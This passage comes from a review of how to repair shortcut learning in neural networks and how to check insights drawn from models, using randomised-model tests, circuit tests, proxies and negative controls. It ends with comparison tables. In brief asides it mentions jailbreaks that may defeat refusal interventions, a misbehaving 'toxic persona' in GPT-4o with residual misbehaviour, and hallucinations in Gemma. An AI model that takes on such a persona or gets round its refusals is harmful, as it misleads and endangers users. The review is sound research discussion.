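In the earlier collection of 1,000 X-rays, a network that uses only the marker has an average error of 10%, but it gets every image wrong in the two small groups of 50. A network that uses only the lungs, and is right 80% of the time in every group, has an average error of 20%. Ordinary training prefers the first network. Engineers can change that by minimising the error of whichever group is doing worst:

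minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average error in group *g*. The worst-group errors of the two networks are 100% and 20%, so this rule prefers the second.

The training procedure gives each group a weight q_g. After each step, it multiplies the weight by exp(η L_g), where L_g is the group's error and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.1 and 2.1 (on the logarithmic scale used in training), η = 0.5 raises the second group's weight from 50% to 73%. Simple rebalancing depends only on how many images a group contains, while this method also responds to how hard they are. It stops helping if the network memorises all the training images, because every group's error is then close to zero. Engineers can limit memorising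 by penalising large parameters or stopping training early.

Another repair needs less computation because it changes only the network's last layer, which usually computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before. Engineers freeze everything else and refit those weights on a small balanced set, here 50 images from each group. A network that relies on the marker may still detect signs of disease in its earlier layers, and refitting can give those signs more weight. Refitting can't add signs that the earlier layers never learned to detect.

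The occupation classifier can be used to compare retraining a last layer with a repair guided by explanations. The classifier was a linear formula on the activity of a frozen language model, so training it on balanced data amounts to retraining a last layer. Overall, that did about as well as switching off the gender features and then retraining on the biased data, and it did about three points better in the worst group. But it required biographies of female professors and male nurses, which the repair guided by explanations did not need because people had read the features and recognised which ones represented gender.

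Engineers can even rebalance without knowing what the shortcut is. They train a network once, collect the training images it gets wrong, and count those more heavily in a second round. The marker-only network gets exactly the 100 images in the small groups wrong, so counting each of them nine times balances the collection, even though nobody has noticed the marker. The method also gives extra weight to mislabelled images, and it works only if the first network has not memorised the labels of the images it would otherwise get wrong.

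| Repair | What engineers need beforehand | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the worst group | A group label for every training image | Memorising; empty groups |
| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set | Earlier layers that lack the real signs |
| Counting errors more heavily | No knowledge of the shortcut | Memorising; many wrong labels; empty groups |
| Removing what an explanation reveals | Someone who recognises the fault | A misleading explanation; other shortcuts |

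### Where explanation adds most

Methods that don't use explanations have trouble with the first COVID-19 data set. The source always matched the diagnosis, so there were no exceptions to count more heavily and no way to draw a balanced set. An engineer who knows from an explanation that the network uses the laterality markers can at least mask them and tell the next hospital what to collect. A training method that removes a shortcut without identifying it doesn't provide that information. When engineers already know about the shortcut and have enough exceptions, an explanation adds little to the repair, although it may help to confirm that the repair worked.

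Explanation is most useful for discovery when the data are raw, a network predicts them well, and an experiment can test the hypotheses it suggests. The spacing of Nanog motifs is the clearest example, because counting the distances between motifs in the genome would have been misleading. When the data are a table with a few meaningful columns, a scientist should try a readable model first, because it may find the same pattern and leaves much less to explain.

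## What makes an insight taken from a model reliable?

Errors can enter at several steps between a model and an insight about the world, and no single test covers them all, so researchers need a series of checks. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a computer, and to run experiments on cells or patients only for the claims that pass.

### State the claim

Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence of a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activity also changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal, at least for the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the model has no other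 mechanism for refusing, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe a mere correlation as a cause.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask anyone who makes a causal claim about a network to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a good score on some test as support for a causal claim without explaining why. They also report that such sections were absent from a larger set of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions wouldn't show up.

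For a claim about the world, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) recommends starting with a precise question and asking whether even a perfect model could answer it. In its example, a researcher wants to know how students' marks in Portuguese relate to their marks in mathematics, and has a network *m* that predicts the mathematics mark from everything recorded about a student, *x*. The answer for a Portuguese mark *p* is

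expected mathematics mark = average of m(x) over students whose Portuguese mark is p

A good network can therefore answer this question, but even a good one cannot show whether better Portuguese lessons would raise marks in mathematics, because the method covers only associations, not causes.

### Run the method on a randomised model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The neuroscientists had tested a great many regions without allowing for chance, as was then common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes its name from this study, turns the earlier randomisation test for saliency maps into a statistical test for any explanation method. Researchers apply the method to *B* copies of a network with random parameters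 and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 8/101, or about 8%. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, so 20 are enough for a rough test.

The paper tested this on BERT, an early language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since the words already contain much of it and random layers preserve it.

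Researchers can also randomise part of a network. In Pythia-160m, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45 before the text had passed through any layer. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. By the last layers, the trained network did clearly better than the random versions, so training improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

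This check catches methods that would produce a convincing result regardless of what the network had learned. The paper calls it "a low bar", because a method's results can depend on training and still misdescribe what the network does.

### Change the model and predict the result

A faithful explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this idea into three strict tests for circuits:

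- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how little a useless connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and take them out again.

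Of the six published circuits tested, the two that programmers had built into a network passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. The discovered circuits were still far from random collections of parts, and for two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. Circuits like these may be useful approximations, but "the circuit for this task" is too strong a description.

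Switching off parts of a model one at a time can miss a mechanism that has a backup. In an example from *The Dead Salmons*, two units, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only those tests would conclude that both are irrelevant. But switching on either unit when the input is "no" changes the output to "yes". Researchers should therefore try several kinds of intervention.

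An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study in which changing a model's activity along the direction for a known feature produced the expected behaviour. Changing it along a direction at right angles to the first produced the same behaviour. Without this second test, the researchers would have had good reason to think that the model relied on the first direction.

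Reliability also depends on how the examples are chosen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists as a problem in the field that researchers often cherry-pick examples on which their method does well. Drawing the examples at random would avoid this. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) also recommends using several complementary tests of faithfulness and designing experiments that could prove the explanation wrong. An explanation that passes all of these tests still describes only the model.

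### Repeat with new seeds and other architectures

A pattern may be a quirk of one training run. To check, researchers can retrain the network from different random starting values (seeds) and on different samples of the data, then try another type of network. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that repeating an experiment with the same software and hardware shows only that it is repeatable. To show that it is reproducible, researchers must change the instruments, the people and the analysis while asking the same scientific question.

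Researchers also need to repeat the explanation method. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so whether researchers find a particular feature can depend on the size they choose.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* uses repeated training to put an error band around an explanation. In the school example, the band is narrow for Portuguese marks between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the trained models, so a curve from a single network could look precise and be badly wrong. The band also assumes that the training procedure gives the right answer on average, which nobody can test. If every run makes the same mistake, the band will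 be narrow but in the wrong place.

In the roadmap by Dale and colleagues, Mengaldo says that scientists should treat unstable or irreproducible explanations as unusable. That is a sensible rule for a single explanation, but disagreement between explanations can be informative. If equally accurate networks rely on different inputs, the data probably can't distinguish between those inputs, and researchers know what kind of new data to collect.

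### Build a proxy from the explanation

An explanation may be faithful and stable but describe only a minor part of what the model does. A proxy model built from the named patterns alone can reveal this, through the share of performance it recovers:

share recovered = (proxy's score − guessing) / (model's score − guessing)

If the model has an AUROC of 0.90 and the proxy 0.82, the proxy recovers 0.32/0.40, or 80%, of the model's performance above chance (0.5). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests a similar measure for circuits, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete. A high share doesn't prove that the model uses the named patterns, because the proxy may do well with patterns that merely correlate with the ones the model uses. A proxy built from a shortcut would also score well on data that contain the shortcut.

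People can take the place of the proxy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that an explanation should help scientists make correct predictions, design experiments or solve problems they couldn't before. It calls this Michie's ultra-strong criterion, and says a 2018 experiment showed people meeting it with short programs that a machine had learned. Testing people in this way would catch an explanation that sounds clear but teaches them nothing.

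### Fix the hypothesis, then test it on new data

Searching through many patterns makes the best one look stronger than it is. Suppose researchers test whether 1,000 measurements from 100 people correlate with a diagnosis, and none of the measurements is related to it. The strongest correlation will still be about 0.3. In a new group of people, the same measurement will have a correlation close to zero. Researchers should therefore write down the measurement, the expected direction of the effect and the method of analysis before anyone looks at the new data. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its rules because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses, but the exemption ends when someone claims that a hypothesis is true.

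A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one test achieves. Suppose 2% of candidate hypotheses are true, and a test detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones. For 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| | True | False | Chance that a survivor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After passing one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After passing a second, independent test | 12.8 | 2.45 | 84% |

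A hypothesis that passes one test is still probably false, because false candidates far outnumbered true ones at the start. Each independent test it passes multiplies its odds of being true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. But if experts had chosen the candidates so well that 20% were true, passing a single test would raise the chance to 80%. Failing a test doesn't disprove a hypothesis, since the two tests together discard about seven of the 20 true ones.

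The second test needs new data. A false hypothesis may pass the first test because of a chance pattern in the data, and that pattern will still be there if the same data are analysed again. In the extreme case, the same 16 true and 49 false hypotheses pass again, and the chance that a passing hypothesis is true stays at 25%.

New data from the same source can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose 20 of the 49 false hypotheses passed because of the way one hospital handles its blood samples, and the new samples come from that hospital too. Those 20 pass again, along with 5% of the other 29. About 21 false hypotheses then survive alongside 13 true ones, so the chance that a surviving hypothesis is true rises only to 37%. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) says that independence "is not binary" and asks researchers to state whether a second test used different data, models, institutions,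 instruments, protocols or analyses, instead of just counting the tests.

### Look for confounders with negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent but a suspected confounder would still operate. In the earlier example of heart recordings, the clinic with most of the B cases might have had a recorder that distorted the highlighted stretch of the heartbeat. Researchers could check this by comparing recordings of healthy people from that clinic and from others. Condition B can't cause a difference between healthy people, so if that stretch differs, the recorder is a likely cause.

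This control would miss the drug that patients with B often take, because healthy people don't take it. To check for the drug's effect, researchers would need recordings of people who take it for another illness. Each negative control covers only the confounders it was designed for, so it can't rule out one that nobody has suspected.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do open-ended research, scores this kind of check. It gives up to 15 points for control testing, including three for a control with no signal, such as random labels or an untreated sample. The largest single award, four points, is for testing a rival explanation that makes a different prediction.

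### Intervene on the world, or prove the claim

A randomised experiment can control for confounders that nobody has thought of. If a coin flip decides which cells or patients receive a treatment, no hidden factor can systematically determine which ones get it, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. The result may still not apply to other kinds of cells or patients, and the treatment may have changed more than the researchers intended. In mathematics, a proof settles the exact statement proved, but not any broader conjecture the same pattern might suggest.

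Scientists can't always test an insight by experiment. Astronomers can't rearrange the planets, and doctors can't give people a disease to study its effects. They have to rely on the other kinds of outside support that Oh and Jin accept, though Oh and Jin don't say what makes such support good enough. *Discovery Foundation Models* offers a partial answer. Proofs, experiments and replications support different kinds of claim, so none is always the strongest, and a claim that would change laboratory practice or use a lot of resources needs stronger and more independent tests.

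### Check a repair

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* contrasts an auditor, who distrusts the model and has some standard to check it against, with a scientist, who trusts the model enough to learn from it. It recommends several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws scientific conclusions, so improving a model is often a step towards discovering new knowledge with it.

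The main way to test a repair is to measure the model's performance on data where the shortcut is absent or unrelated to the answer. As with the COVID-19 detectors, this test can't reveal a shortcut that is present in both the old and new data.

Engineers should also compare the original and repaired classifiers case by case. Suppose the original gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong and the repaired one gets 120 wrong. If the original had classified 30 of those 120 correctly, the repair has introduced 30 new errors, and engineers should find out what those images have in common. They can then apply the explanation method to the repaired classifier, preferably along with one not used in the repair.

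Finally, they should try the simplest alternative fix on the same data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether explanations of a model's internal workings can help engineers achieve their goals better than methods that don't use information about those workings.

### How the main cases compare

A dash in the tables below means that no result is known, not that a method failed. No test on a randomised network is known for any of the discoveries. Davies and colleagues used plain gradients in their work on knots, and that method has passed the test on image classifiers.

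| Discovery | Explanation tested on the model | New data | Confounders | Experiment or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knots: signature and slope | Passed: proxies with three inputs, then with the slope alone, matched the network | First version failed on specially built knots | Unlikely in exact data | Corrected version proved |
| Symmetric groups | Passed: same pattern in ten retrained networks | Passed: formula held in about three million graphs | Unlikely in exact data | Proved for one way of splitting each graph |
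| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Partly: another network could learn them, but steering tested only known themes | Partly: four players improved on new puzzles | No known control group of players | – |
| Class of antibiotics | – | Passed: laboratory tests of 283 compounds | – | Passed in bacteria and infected mice |
| Spacing of Nanog motifs | Passed: simulated insertions, and five networks | Partly: similar spacing between Sox2 and Nanog in other data | Partly: insertions into random DNA avoid counting viral copies | Partly: edits in cells tested which motif helps which, but not the spacing |
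| Barriers in yeast DNA | Partly: simulated insertions | Partly: over half lie near boundaries mapped by another technique | Partly: researchers subtracted the enzyme's preferences | – |
| DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's | Partly: proxy model built, but only gradients inside the network | Weak: 25 people | Partly: ranking within each person | – |
| Law of gravity (rediscovered) | Passed: formula predicted orbits better than the network | Passed: later years | – | Law already known |

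| Repair | Fault confirmed | Result without the shortcut | New or remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma in the pneumonia model | Passed: visible in the model itself | – | Chest pain and lung disease had the same problem |
| Copyright tag on horse photographs | Passed: researchers removed and added the tag | – | Hurdles could take the tag's place |
| Markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Passed: researchers swapped the markers | Failed: networks trained on better-matched data still did much worse elsewhere | Image edges and patient position |
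| Gender in the occupation classifier | Passed: researchers switched features off | Passed: accuracy in the worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% | Slightly lower accuracy for people who fit the old pattern |
| "Toxic persona" in GPT-4o | Passed: steering worked in both directions | Passed, but mainly through more fine-tuning | Some other misbehaviour remained |
| Hallucinations in Gemma | Not needed: training used probe scores | Partly: 58% fewer, but one model both labelled the examples and graded the answers | Small drop on one test of knowledge |
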